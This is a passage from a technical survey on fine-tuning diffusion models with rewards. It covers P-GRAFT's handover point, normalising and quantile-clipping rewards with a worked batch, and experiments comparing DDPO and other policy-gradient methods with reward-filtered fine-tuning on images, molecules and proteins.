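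With a perfect network, P-GRAFT would have no advantage in reward over GRAFT. The case for it rests on a trade-off between bias and variance. An earlier, noisier $x_t$ is a weaker predictor of the final score, so selection is less accurate. But the distribution at that noise level is simpler, so the network should make smaller errors in learning it. Anil and colleagues support the second point with a theorem about the gradient of the log-density, which is what a denoising network in effect learns. They measure how far this gradient deviates from that of pure Gaussian noise, square the deviation and add it up over the noise levels. In a time scale where the original signal shrinks as $e^{-t}$, the total above level $t$ is at most $e^{-2t}/(1-e^{-2t})$ times the total below it. At $t = 1$, where 37% of the signal's amplitude remains, this factor is 0.16. A function that is close to a simple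 one is not necessarily easy for a network to learn, so the theorem makes the argument plausible but does not prove it.

The QM9 experiment provides more direct evidence. The oracle was the pass-or-fail stability test, and GRAFT and P-GRAFT both used de-duplication. The standard sampler included ReDeNoise, a corrector that improves molecules during generation but requires extra computation. Each sampling round produced 32,768 molecules.

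| Method | Stable, with corrector (%) | Stable, without corrector (%) | Distinct, with corrector (%) | Sampling rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 90.50 | 84.00 | 95.60 | – |
| GRAFT | 90.76 | 87.13 | 96.04 | 90 |
| P-GRAFT, pretrained model does the last half | 90.46 | 84.57 | 95.70 | 10 |
| P-GRAFT, pretrained model does the last quarter | 92.61 | 88.36 | 95.32 | 10 |

P-GRAFT with the later handover raised stability from 90.50% to 92.61%, which cut the share of unstable molecules by about a fifth. GRAFT used nine times as many samples but gained only 0.26 points, about the size of the reported uncertainty. Without the corrector, GRAFT gained 3.1 points, so much of its improvement apparently came from fixing errors that the corrector could already fix.

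Anil and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in stability remains once $x_t$ is known, and their numbers allow a check of the trade-off. The total variance was 0.134, which corresponds to the 84% of stable molecules without the corrector. It was still 0.131 halfway through denoising and 0.085 with a quarter of the steps left. Let $p$ be the overall stable share and $q(x_t)$ the probability that a particular intermediate sample ends as a stable molecule. Selection favours intermediate samples in proportion to $q$, so, leaving de-duplication aside, a perfect fit would give a stable share of

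$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[q^2]}{p} = p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{p}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}(q)$ is the total variance minus the remaining variance. The formula gives 84.4% for the halfway handover and 89.9% for the later one, compared with actual results of 84.6% and 88.4%. With the later handover, P-GRAFT achieved about three quarters of the possible gain. With a perfect fit, GRAFT would produce 100% stable molecules, but it achieved only a fifth of the possible gain. Every training example was stable, so the shortfall arose in learning from the selected molecules.

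An image's score is largely settled much earlier in denoising than a molecule's. On the text-to-image task, the first quarter of the denoising steps determined 59% of the variance in VQAScore, and the first three quarters determined 90%. An image's layout forms early and largely decides whether the right objects are present, whereas a molecule's stability depends on small adjustments near the end. With the best of 100 images per prompt, GRAFT reached a VQAScore of 71.20, and P-GRAFT with the last quarter left to the pretrained model reached 71.79. When Anil and colleagues instead used the fine-tuned model only for the last quarter, the score was 67.05, barely above the pretrained model's 66.32.

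Beyond ordinary filtering, P-GRAFT only requires the trainer to store one extra intermediate sample per output and adjust the noise schedule so that training starts from $x_t$. A low-rank adapter makes the handover easy, since switching it off restores the pretrained model. The best handover point depends on the task, and a poor choice can cancel the benefit, as the halfway handover did for molecules. With a deterministic sampler, $x_t$ determines the finished output at every noise level, so an earlier handover no longer makes the selection less accurate.

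## Normalising and quantile-clipping the final reward

A top-$K$ filter uses only the ranking of the samples, so it gives the same result whether the oracle returns bytes, kilobytes or their logarithm. PPO multiplies each trajectory's gradient by a number derived from the reward, so the size of the reward affects the update. Black and colleagues note that trainers rarely use raw rewards and usually rescale them to zero mean and unit variance. Some methods also limit extreme values.

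### Problems with raw scores

The reward's unit is the smallest problem. Measuring file size in bytes instead of kilobytes multiplies every gradient by 1,000, but an optimiser such as AdamW largely cancels this constant factor.

Raw rewards can give samples in the same batch very different weights. Suppose the text reader scores signs for an easy prompt at 0.8 to 0.9 and signs for a hard one at 0.2 to 0.3. Training then reinforces even the worst easy sign much more strongly than the best hard one. The spread of the scores can also understate real differences. When Black and colleagues compared LLaVA's descriptions with the prompts, a small change in the similarity score could mean a large difference in relevance.

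Simulators can also produce extreme values. Atoms placed almost on top of each other have an enormous energy, and some calculations fail. Other errors can produce falsely good scores. *CrystalGRPO* (Su, Xue and Zhu, 2026) trained a generator of crystal structures to minimise the energy predicted by a neural network. This network can predict energies that are far too low for structures unlike its training data, and a single such prediction could dominate an update.

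### Normalising by prompt

DDPO's advantage is

$$A = \frac{r(x_0, c) - \mu_c}{\sigma_c},$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the running mean and standard deviation for prompt $c$. It needs running statistics because a single batch contains too few images per prompt. In the file-size experiments, Black and colleagues drew prompts at random from 398 animals, so a batch of 256 images had on average 0.64 images per prompt. Over 50,000 images, each prompt came up about 126 times.

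As the model improves, the running mean lags behind its current rewards, which Gupta and colleagues warn may bias training. However, if the mean excludes the image being scored, an outdated mean adds noise but does not change the expected gradient, ignoring ratio clipping. Improvement also widens the spread between old and new rewards, so the running standard deviation $\sigma_c$ becomes too large and the advantages too small. Anil and colleagues tried an exponential moving average, which gives recent rewards more weight, as the baseline for each prompt in a version of DDPO.

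Group normalisation avoids outdated statistics, but dividing by the standard deviation changes what the model learns. With large groups, the expected gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\frac{1}{\sigma_c}\,\nabla_\theta J_c\right],$$

where $J_c$ is the expected reward for prompt $c$. A prompt whose scores have a spread of 0.02 thus counts ten times as much as one with a spread of 0.2. This is useful if the two prompts merely have different scales. If the images for the first prompt are equally good and the spread is scoring noise, it amplifies the noise.

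For a pass-or-fail oracle, the effect has an exact form. If a prompt succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\,\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

Training therefore increases $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of $p$. A prompt with a 2% success rate gets 3.6 times the weight of one with a 50% rate, so normalisation shifts training towards hard prompts and those that almost always succeed.

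Dividing by the standard deviation discards even more in very small groups. With two images per prompt, the advantages are always $+1$ and $-1$, whether the scores differ by 0.001 or by 10, so PPO learns only from ranks, as a filter does. An image with score $r$ has an advantage of $2F(r) - 1$ when averaged over possible partners, where $F(r)$ is the share of the model's images for that prompt that score below $r$.

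Dividing the reward by $\sigma_c$ also changes the strength of a KL penalty. Maximising $r/\sigma_c - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ is the same as maximising $r - \alpha\sigma_c\,\mathrm{KL}$, so the penalty is weaker relative to the original reward for prompts whose scores vary little.

Some methods fit the model to the rewards directly, and for them centring is a necessity. Rearranging the optimum of the KL-regularised objective gives

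$$r(x, c) = \alpha \log\frac{p^*(x \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x \mid c)} + \alpha \log Z(c).$$

The last term is an unknown constant for each prompt, so a model can't fit its log-probabilities to absolute rewards. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) removes the constant by subtracting an average within each prompt before comparing rewards.

### Quantile clipping

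Normalisation alone copes badly with extreme values, because they inflate the standard deviation by which it divides all the rewards. Quantile clipping limits them first. The trainer chooses two quantiles of the batch, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, and replaces any reward beyond them by the value at the nearer one:

$$\tilde r_i = \min\big(\max(r_i,\ q_{0.1}),\ q_{0.9}\big).$$

Statisticians call this winsorising. It changes rewards but removes no samples.

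"Clipping" also refers to two other operations in the same training loop. Ratio clipping applies to the importance ratio, which is a denoising step's new probability divided by its old one. Gradient clipping shortens a gradient vector that exceeds a set length but keeps its direction. DDPO uses both, with a maximum gradient length of 1, but Black and colleagues do not describe clipping the rewards. Gradient clipping cannot replace reward clipping, because if one failed simulation determines the gradient's direction, it still does after the gradient is shortened. Zhou and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues ran experiments without clipping, but they removed only ratio clipping.

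#### A worked batch

Consider ten rewards for the same prompt:

$$-12,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3,\ 0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0.5,\ 0.6,\ 9.$$

The first of the ten samples crashed the simulator, and the last is either a remarkable success or an error. The rewards have a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 4.76, so after standardisation the eight ordinary samples have advantages between about 0.03 and 0.13. PPO therefore makes all eight slightly more probable and hardly distinguishes the best of them from the worst.

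With linear interpolation between neighbouring values, the 10th percentile is −1.11 and the 90th is 1.44. Clipping replaces −12 and 9 with these values, which changes the mean to 0.31 and the standard deviation to 0.59. After normalisation, the ordinary samples range from about −0.36 to 0.49, so PPO discourages the worse half of them and encourages the better half.

The table shows the advantages of four of the samples under this and other treatments. The last row gives the weights of a filter.

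| Treatment | −12 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardise | −2.52 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.90 |
| Standardise, then cap at ±5 | −2.52 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.90 |
| Clip at the 10th and 90th percentiles, then standardise | −2.41 | −0.36 | 0.49 | 1.91 |
| Clip to a fixed range of −1 to 1, then standardise | −2.63 | −0.37 | 0.66 | 1.48 |
| Keep the top 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Quantile clipping mainly affects the eight ordinary samples, whose share of the total absolute advantage rises from 12% to 28%. It hardly changes the advantages of the two extreme samples. Standardisation alone bounds the outliers, since no advantage in a batch of $n$ samples can exceed $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 3 for ten samples. Capping the standardised advantages does not help here, because dividing by the standard deviation has already compressed the ordinary samples.

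#### Batch size and the order of operations

Ten samples are too few for reliable quantiles. If the crashed simulation had returned −120 instead of −12, the interpolated 10th percentile would be −11.91, and the ordinary samples would again have nearly equal advantages, from 0.23 to 0.37. In a batch of 256, the 10th percentile stays at an ordinary value with up to 25 crashes. If many more than a tenth of the simulations crash, the percentile is a crash value, so the lower limit does nothing.

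*Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025), which studies learning from demonstrations rather than diffusion models, divides rewards by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of a batch. It advises against batches smaller than 16. Even with 16 samples, an interpolated 5th percentile depends on the lowest reward in the batch. Removing this dependence requires at least 21 samples.

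If a batch contains several prompts, clipping raw rewards at quantiles of the whole batch mostly affects the good images for easy prompts and the bad images for hard ones. Subtracting each prompt's baseline before clipping avoids this.

### The costs of clipping

With fixed limits $a$ and $b$, clipping replaces the expected reward by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{clip}(r, a, b)\big] = a + \int_a^b P(r > u)\,du.$$

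The model gains from raising a score between $a$ and $b$, but not from raising it further above $b$. This can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose one model always scores 0.5, while the other scores 0.3 on 90% of its samples and 9 on the rest. Their expected rewards are 0.5 and 1.17. With $b = 1.44$, they become 0.5 and 0.41, so the first model ranks higher, although a chemist looking for one outstanding molecule would probably prefer the second.

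When the clipping limits are batch quantiles, they change at every iteration, so training no longer maximises a single fixed objective. Clipping also gives all samples above the upper limit the same reward, however much their scores differ. In a batch of 256 with that limit at the 90th percentile, this affects the best 26 samples.

#### Rare successes

Clipping can remove the signal completely when the oracle is pass-or-fail. If 2% of samples succeed, the 95th percentile is 0, so clipping there sets every reward to 0 and every advantage is 0. Without clipping, a success would have an advantage of 7 and a failure would have an advantage of −0.14.

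The signal disappears abruptly when a batch of 256 has fewer than 13 successes, because the interpolated 95th percentile is then 0 and clipping sets every reward to 0. With exactly 13 successes, the percentile is 0.25. Clipping reduces each success from 1 to 0.25, but standardisation then gives the same advantages as the original rewards. A model with a 2% success rate averages about five successes per batch and reaches 13 in fewer than one batch in 300, so it would have to improve considerably before it received a regular training signal.

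Such rare successes are realistic in molecular design. *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning-Guided Diffusion Models for 3D De Novo Molecular Design* (2025) compares several methods, and for some of them it gives a molecule a reward of 1 only if every target property passes a cutoff based on the top 10% of molecules for that property. If the properties were independent, 1% of molecules would pass two such cutoffs and 0.1% would pass three. This kind of reward has no extreme values to remove, so clipping can only do harm.

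#### Moving quantiles and fixed caps

Quantile limits shift with the model's rewards. If every reward in the worked batch increases by 5, both percentiles increase by 5 and the advantages stay the same. Quantile clipping therefore bounds the influence of a single sample but does not limit how high the score can rise, so it is a weak defence against proxy exploitation.

A fixed cap limits how far training can raise the score, because once all samples score above it, their rewards tie and the gradient vanishes. Su and colleagues clip the difference in energy per atom between a generated crystal and the reference structure to between −3 and 15. The upper limit gives invalid structures roughly the same worst reward. The lower limit keeps implausibly low predicted energies from dominating the update.

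Choosing a fixed cap requires knowing which scores are plausible, and a high cap still leaves the advantages of good samples compressed together. Suppose nine crystals in a group have energy differences from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.05, while a tenth is invalid and gets 15. If energy is the only reward, the other nine have standardised advantages between 0.29 and 0.38, hardly better separated than the ordinary samples in the worked batch. Su and colleagues partly avoid this by adding a second reward for matching the reference structure.

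### Filtering as a quantile rule

A filter that keeps the top 10% of samples also sets its threshold at a quantile, giving samples above it a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. Both this filter and clipping rewards at the 90th percentile treat the best tenth as equal. Clipping preserves differences among the remaining samples, down to the lower limit, while filtering discards them.

The two rules also respond differently to errors. The filter discards the crashed simulation in the worked batch, so that sample's score has no effect on training. But the filter trains only on the sample that scored 9, which would do serious harm if that score is an error. Keeping the top three samples would reduce its share to a third, close to the 32% of the total absolute advantage it accounts for under quantile clipping. Ranking makes a filter insensitive to the size of an error, but a sample with a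 falsely high score still passes.

Filtering corresponds to reshaping the reward, according to the lemma of Anil and colleagues. With a sharp threshold, the reshaped reward is constant above the threshold and minus infinity below it, so a perfectly fitted model would never produce a rejected sample. Quantile clipping, by contrast, shrinks the differences between rewards, so the optimum stays closer to the pretrained model under the same KL penalty.

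A filter also gives bad samples no negative weight, so it lowers their probability only by raising that of the good samples, since probabilities sum to one. Subtracting the kept fraction $a$ from the weights would make the bad samples' weights negative. On the first update, this would reduce the noise in the gradient but leave its expected value unchanged, because $a$ is only a baseline, provided the log-probabilities are exact and the samples come from the current model. The two rules differ once the trainer makes many updates on the same batch. With weights of 0 and 1, training settles on the distribution of the kept samples, whereas with negative weights the objective can keep rising as the bad samples become less probable, so PPO needs ratio clipping to stop it.

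The reward reshaping and the training method are separate choices. A trainer could give PPO a reward of 1 for the top 10% of samples and 0 for the rest, which standardisation would turn into advantages of 3 and −0.33. PPO would then use the same information as the filter but would still make the rejected samples less likely.

### Published uses

A one-sided version of the idea appears in LaSRO, a method for image models that sample in one or two steps. Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, train a differentiable network to imitate the oracle. They normalise its output $R$ as

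$$S = \min\left(\frac{R - \bar R}{R_{90}},\ 1\right),$$

where $\bar R$ is a moving average and $R_{90}$ is a moving 90th percentile of $R - \bar R$. There is no lower limit. With the statistics of the worked batch, the formula would turn 9 into 1 but −12 into −8.2.

This cap works differently from one in PPO because LaSRO sends the gradient of $S$ back into the image model. Above the cap, $S$ is constant and its gradient is zero, so the image has no further effect. In PPO, a clipped sample still has the largest advantage in the batch. This difference may also be why LaSRO has no lower limit, since one would make the gradient zero for the worst images. Jia and colleagues report that the normalisation and cap stabilised training and made the learning rates and loss weights easier to tune. Their ablations test other parts of the method, such as the network behind the imitation reward, but not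 the cap.

ReDiF, Tighkhorshid and colleagues' method for training fast copies of diffusion models, standardises the advantage over a batch of mixed prompts or image classes, then caps it at −5 and 5. They consider this mixing reasonable because the reward compares each image with the original model's output for the same input, so scores should be comparable across inputs.

The cap can take effect only in batches of at least 27 images, because of the $\sqrt{n-1}$ bound. ReDiF used 3,200 images over 400 updates, or eight per update. If each update had its own batch of eight, no advantage could exceed 2.65 and the cap would never apply. In larger batches, this kind of cap preserves more of the advantage of rare successes than quantile clipping does. With a 2% success rate, it would reduce the advantage of a success from 7 to 5, whereas quantile clipping would remove it.

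The closest recent use of quantile clipping in reinforcement learning for diffusion models comes from Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. For each prompt, they generate two images from the same starting noise that differ only in random choices inside the network. Each image's advantage is its reward minus its partner's. They winsorise these differences across the batch of 64 pairs and divide them by a scale based on the interquartile range. Using a common scale for all pairs preserves the size of each difference, which normalising within a pair would lose.

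Combining clipping with a robust scale makes sense. In the worked batch, the interquartile range is 0.25, so scaling by it does not let the extremes compress the ordinary samples. But the crashed sample would lie 49 interquartile ranges below the median, so this scale needs clipping more than the standard deviation does.

In Shen and colleagues' image experiment, the full method took 25 training steps to pass the reward that Flow-GRPO reached after 50. The two methods also explore differently, so this result does not show how much winsorising contributed, and none of the main experiments tests the method without it.

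No published ablation appears to compare diffusion PPO with and without quantile clipping while keeping everything else the same. The case for clipping therefore rests on arithmetic like the worked batch's and on general reports of more stable training. The nearest controlled evidence concerns another quantile-based way to reshape rewards, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is based on the average reward beyond a quantile. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* reports ablations that removed one component at a time, and CVaR was among the components with the clearest benefit on small-molecule tasks. Removing components generally had weaker effects on protein tasks.

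## Experiments that compare the two routes

In 2023, two groups found that reinforcement learning on the denoising steps beat fine-tuning on filtered or reward-weighted samples. But in 2025, Anil and colleagues found that filtering improved the model, while PPO left it slightly worse than before. The most likely reason for the difference is that PPO had more than ten times as many oracle calls per prompt in the 2023 experiments.

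### The 2023 results in favour of PPO

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with fine-tuning on the top 10% of images for each prompt. Both methods started from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used the same optimiser and learning rate. The three tasks rewarded small files, large files and a high aesthetic score. The file-size tasks used 398 animal names as prompts, and the aesthetic task used 45 animal names. DDPO scored clearly higher on all three tasks for the same number of reward evaluations.

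DDPO used 256 images per round and the filter used 10,000, so 50,000 oracle calls allowed 195 rounds of DDPO but only five of filtering. DDPO therefore trained on much fresher samples. This probably does not fully explain its lead, because the filter also fell short with smaller, more frequent rounds, although overfitting may have held it back in those runs.

The two methods also did different amounts of training for the same number of oracle calls. DDPO made 50 gradient passes per image, or 2.5 million for 50,000 images, while the filter made 256,000 over its five rounds, about a tenth as many. Each method took roughly four hours for 50,000 images, but they ran on different generations of Google's TPU chips, so the times can't be used to compare their compute.

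Fan and colleagues compared their policy-gradient method, DPOK, with supervised fine-tuning on reward-weighted images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a separate low-rank adapter for each of four prompts, including "A green colored rabbit" and "Four wolves in the park". The reward was ImageReward, a model trained on human judgements of images. DPOK generated 20,000 images during training, while the supervised baseline drew all of its 20,000 from the pretrained model. Both methods included a form of KL penalty. DPOK reached a higher ImageReward score on all four prompts. Eight people also compared images from the two models and on average preferred DPOK's for both prompt match and quality.

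DPOK's supervised baseline favored high-reward images less strongly than a filter does. In effect, it weighted each image by its reward plus a constant, and the derivation requires every weight to be positive. If the weights have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the reweighting raises the average reward by $s/m$ standard deviations. Roughly normal weights that are almost never negative have a mean of at least $2s$, so the gain is at most about half a standard deviation. Keeping the top 10% of normally distributed scores raises the average by 1.755 standard deviations. DPOK's win over this baseline is therefore weaker evidence against filtering than the DDPO experiments are.

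Fan and colleagues attribute the result to the pretrained model's support, the set of images it can produce. They argue that supervised fine-tuning imitates images from inside that set, whereas online training can move outside it. Taken literally, this can't explain the difference, because Gaussian denoising steps give every image some probability and DPOK's KL penalty would rule out leaving the support. The argument is stronger in practical terms, because an image with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not appear among 20,000 samples, but a model that improves in stages can make it steadily more likely.

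### The 2025 result in favour of filtering

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to match prompts better, using VQAScore as the oracle. They trained one set of models on the 1,600 prompts of GenAI-Bench and another on 5,600 prompts from T2I-CompBench++. The table gives average VQAScores out of 100. The GenAI-Bench scores are for the training prompts, and the other two columns are for new prompts.

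| Model | Trained and tested on GenAI-Bench | Trained on GenAI-Bench, tested on GenEval prompts | Trained on T2I-CompBench++, tested on its validation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 66.87 | 73.49 | 69.20 |
| DDPO | 65.70 | 72.13 | 69.05 |
| GRAFT | 70.51 | 79.85 | 75.88 |
| P-GRAFT, pretrained model does the last quarter | 71.94 | 80.96 | 76.15 |

The reported uncertainty is about 0.15 points in the first and last columns and 0.3 to 0.4 in the middle one. DDPO therefore measurably lowered the model's score on GenAI-Bench and left its score on T2I-CompBench++ unchanged. Both filtering methods also beat SDXL, a larger and newer model, which scored 69.69 on GenAI-Bench without fine-tuning.

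In the GenAI-Bench comparison, GRAFT made ten times as many oracle calls as DDPO because it scored 100 images per prompt and kept the best 10. A smaller run with a best-of-four filter took only 6,400 calls and still gained 3.09 points, or 4.00 with a version of P-GRAFT that left the second half of denoising to the pretrained model. The two methods used nearly equal numbers of calls on T2I-CompBench++.

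| Run | Oracle calls | Gradient calls, each on a batch of 8 | Compute, in millions of forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAFT, GenAI-Bench, top 10 of 100 | 160,000 | 20,000 | 8.5 |
| GRAFT, GenAI-Bench, best of 4 | 6,400 | 2,000 | 0.37 |
| DDPO, GenAI-Bench | 16,000 | 100,000 | 3.2 |
| GRAFT, T2I-CompBench++, best of 4 | 22,400 | 7,000 | 1.3 |
| DDPO, T2I-CompBench++ | 25,600 | 160,000 | 5.1 |

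The last column counts each gradient pass as three forward passes, following Anil and colleagues, and uses 50 denoising steps. Their own estimates in floating-point operations (FLOPs), also counted in forward passes, are 6.88 million for the largest run, 0.304 million for the best-of-four run and 1.024 million for DDPO. These estimates assume 40 steps and 6,400 DDPO trajectories, but the reported DDPO run had 16,000 trajectories. With the actual numbers, DDPO used about nine times as much compute as the best-of-four run and did worse.

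The results also suggest that varied prompts may help more than a strict filter. The GRAFT model trained on T2I-CompBench++ scored 70.97 on GenAI-Bench, slightly above the 70.51 of the model trained on GenAI-Bench, with a seventh of the oracle calls.

Anil and colleagues tried several ways to make DDPO work. With the original clip range of 0.0001, neither a KL penalty nor a per-prompt moving-average baseline improved the results significantly. When they tried clip ranges of 0.1 and 0.2 with lower learning rates, the reward rose briefly, then collapsed after about 150 steps. A KL penalty prevented the collapse, and adding the per-prompt baseline made training smoother still, but the gains remained small.

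They attribute the collapse to importance ratios that reached the edge of the clip range and stopped contributing to the gradient. It is also plausible that the clipping was too weak. If the code averages log-probabilities over the latent's coordinates, a ratio leaves the range of 0.9 to 1.1 only after the mean of a step has moved by roughly a tenth of the step's standard deviation or more, so a clip range of 0.1 would hardly restrain the model. Zhou and colleagues also saw an early rise followed by a collapse when they switched ratio clipping off.

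### Too few oracle calls per prompt

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar failure of DDPO a year earlier in *PRDP*. They first trained it on 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a" followed by an animal. With 51,200 oracle calls, its average score on the preference model HPSv2 rose from 0.2855 to 0.3398, and a separate run raised PickScore from 0.2179 to 0.2664. They then trained DDPO on more than 100,000 prompts with ten times as many calls. It scored below the pretrained model in 10 of 12 comparisons across two rewards and six sets of test prompts, and some of its images were meaningless noise. A faulty implementation is unlikely to be the cause, because DDPO did nearly as well as PRDP on the small prompt set.

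Deng and colleagues attribute the large run's instability to the baseline. Each prompt came up only about five times, too few for a reliable per-prompt mean and standard deviation, so DDPO used the average reward of the whole batch instead. To test this explanation, they removed the per-prompt normalisation from the run with 45 prompts, and that run became unstable too.

Anil and colleagues' data show how misleading it can be to use one baseline for all prompts. The pretrained model averaged 74.83 on the basic prompts of GenAI-Bench, 59.19 on the advanced ones, and 66.32 overall. With the overall average as the baseline, a typical image would have an advantage of +8.5 for a basic prompt and −7.1 for an advanced one. Neither reflects whether the image is good for its prompt, and both are larger in magnitude than the 3 to 5 points that filtering gained. These errors cancel in expectation but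 add a lot of noise to each update.

The next table compares oracle calls per prompt across the experiments. The two DDPO entries for 2023 are based on an assumed 50,000 calls per run.

| Experiment | Prompts | Oracle calls per prompt | Result of the policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOK, one model per prompt (2023) | 1 | 20,000 | Beat reward-weighted fine-tuning |
| DDPO, aesthetic score (2023) | 45 | 1,111 | Beat filtering |
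| DDPO, file size (2023) | 398 | 126 | Beat filtering |
| DDPO, small prompt set in *PRDP* (2024) | 45 | 1,138 | Improved the model greatly |
| DDPO, large prompt set in *PRDP* (2024) | Over 100,000 | 5 | Mostly worse than the pretrained model |
| DDPO, GenAI-Bench (2025) | 1,600 | 10 | Worse than the pretrained model |
| DDPO, T2I-CompBench++ (2025) | 5,600 | 4.6 | No change |

DDPO succeeded with 126 or more calls per prompt and failed with 10 or fewer. The larger prompt sets were also more varied, so the table alone doesn't show whether the failures came from too few calls per prompt or from the variety of prompts. The test without per-prompt normalisation can separate these causes because it kept the same prompts and changed only the baseline.

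Experiments by Gupta and colleagues also suggest that prompt variety is not the whole explanation. DDPO clearly improved the same base model, Stable Diffusion 2, on prompts from T2I-CompBench, the predecessor of T2I-CompBench++. The experiments used different rewards, but they show that DDPO can learn with this base model and this kind of prompt.

A filter avoids the problem because it compares each image only with others for the same prompt. Four oracle calls are enough to find the best of four images. PPO can also compare images within a prompt if it generates several per prompt in each round, as LOOP and Flow-GRPO do. The 2025 failure is therefore evidence against DDPO's running baseline more than against PPO in general.

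Deng and colleagues' own method, proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP), also compares images for the same prompt. At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with the trajectory KL, any two trajectories $a$ and $b$ for the same prompt satisfy

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x^a_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^a_{0:T} \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^b_{0:T} \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^b_{0:T} \mid c)} = \frac{r(x^a_0, c) - r(x^b_0, c)}{\alpha},$$

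because the unknown constant for the prompt cancels in the subtraction. PRDP computes the left-hand side from per-step log-probabilities and trains the model to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. It also limits how far each step's log-probability can move in one round, much as PPO does. On the large prompt set, it raised the HPSv2 score on training prompts from 0.2685 to 0.3175, while DDPO lowered it to 0.2464.

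Deng and colleagues credit the new objective for this stability, but the two methods also grouped their images differently. In each round, PRDP drew eight images for each of 64 prompts, while DDPO drew one for each of 512. A DDPO run with groups of eight would have shown how much of the benefit came from the grouping, but they did not report one.

Group baselines have since become standard in work on flow-matching models, but none of the experiments described here compares reward-filtered fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO or LOOP. The closest evidence is that DiffusionNFT outperforms Flow-GRPO, but unlike filtering, DiffusionNFT also learns from low-scoring images.

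### Batch size, adapters and tuning

Anil and colleagues kept most of DDPO's original settings but reduced the batch size. They sampled 32 images per round and used eight per update, while the original 2023 experiments used 256 and 64. Averaging over an eighth as many images makes the variance of the gradient eight times as large. Their learning rate was also 30 times the original, though higher rates are common for low-rank adapters. Large steps along noisy gradients could explain much of the failure, but no run varied the batch size alone.

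The adapters are unlikely to be the cause. Fan and colleagues trained adapters successfully, and so did Black and colleagues when they compared DDPO with DPOK. That comparison used the same high learning rate as Anil and colleagues, but with only four prompts, so the baseline for each prompt was reliable.

Researchers who compare their new method with an existing one usually have more reason to tune their own. Black and colleagues, who were introducing DDPO, gave the filter the same learning rate and a fixed number of updates per round. Anil and colleagues, who were introducing GRAFT, varied DDPO's clip range, learning rate, penalty and baseline, but report no run with larger batches or with groups of images for the same prompt. They also implemented PRDP, for which they had no official code, and got no significant improvement over the baseline. Since PRDP was built for large prompt sets,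 its failure suggests that missing per-prompt baselines were not the only obstacle in their setup. They suspect the cause was their use of adapters, because Deng and colleagues, who introduced PRDP, had trained all the weights.

The routes also differ in whether the model keeps generating new samples during training. Deng and colleagues tested the effect of this by running PRDP online and offline with the same numbers of oracle calls and gradient updates. The offline version drew all 51,200 images from the pretrained model at the start. The online version matched the offline version's final score within about 10 of its 100 rounds, or roughly 5,000 calls, and continued to improve. The experiment used PRDP's loss, so the size of the effect may differ for reward filtering. It still suggests that an offline baseline, such as the one in the DPOK experiments, is at a serious disadvantage for reasons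 unrelated to its loss.

### Rewards that the pretrained model rarely achieves

A filter depends on the pretrained model producing some good samples, and this may matter as much as the number of oracle calls. *Iterative Distillation for Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models in Biomolecular Design* reports the pretrained model's best samples next to the results of fine-tuning, so readers can check this. It compares its own method, VIDD, on proteins, DNA and small molecules with a supervised baseline that sampled once from the pretrained model and weighted the ordinary training loss by the reward.

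Higher scores are better throughout the table. The β-sheet task rewards proteins for folding into that structure. The docking task rewards small molecules for binding to the protein PARP1. The last two tasks reward proteins for binding to another protein, as measured by ipTM, a confidence score from the structure-prediction program AlphaFold. "Best of N" means the best of 32 samples in the first two rows and the best of 128 in the others.

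| Task | Pretrained | Best of N | Reward-weighted fine-tuning | DDPO | VIDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-sheet share | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Docking to PARP1 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.4 |
| Binding to PD-L1 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Binding to IFNAR2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

DDPO beat the weighted baseline on all four tasks and on a DNA task, where it scored 7.38 against 1.17. The models in these tasks generate samples without prompts or for a single target protein, so one reward baseline fits all samples and DDPO's weakness on large prompt sets doesn't apply.

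The best-of-N column approximates the training data that a one-round filter would have. For binding to PD-L1, the best of 128 samples typically score 0.27. A model that copied them perfectly would score far below DDPO's 0.79, which DDPO could reach only because its samples improved as it trained. However, a network can generalise beyond its training samples and score higher than they do. On the β-sheet task, the weighted baseline scored higher than the best of 32 samples.

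For docking, by contrast, good examples were available. The best of 32 samples typically scores 10.2, higher than any of the fine-tuned models, but the weighted baseline achieved only 0.6 of the possible 3.0 points. A stricter filter might have beaten DDPO here if the model could fit the filtered samples well.

The same distinction may help explain why the image results conflict. The file-size tasks reward ever smaller or larger files, so the best scores probably lie far from anything Stable Diffusion normally produces. VQAScore rewards images that match their prompts, which the pretrained model often produces already, so a filter has many more high-scoring images to keep than in the file-size tasks.

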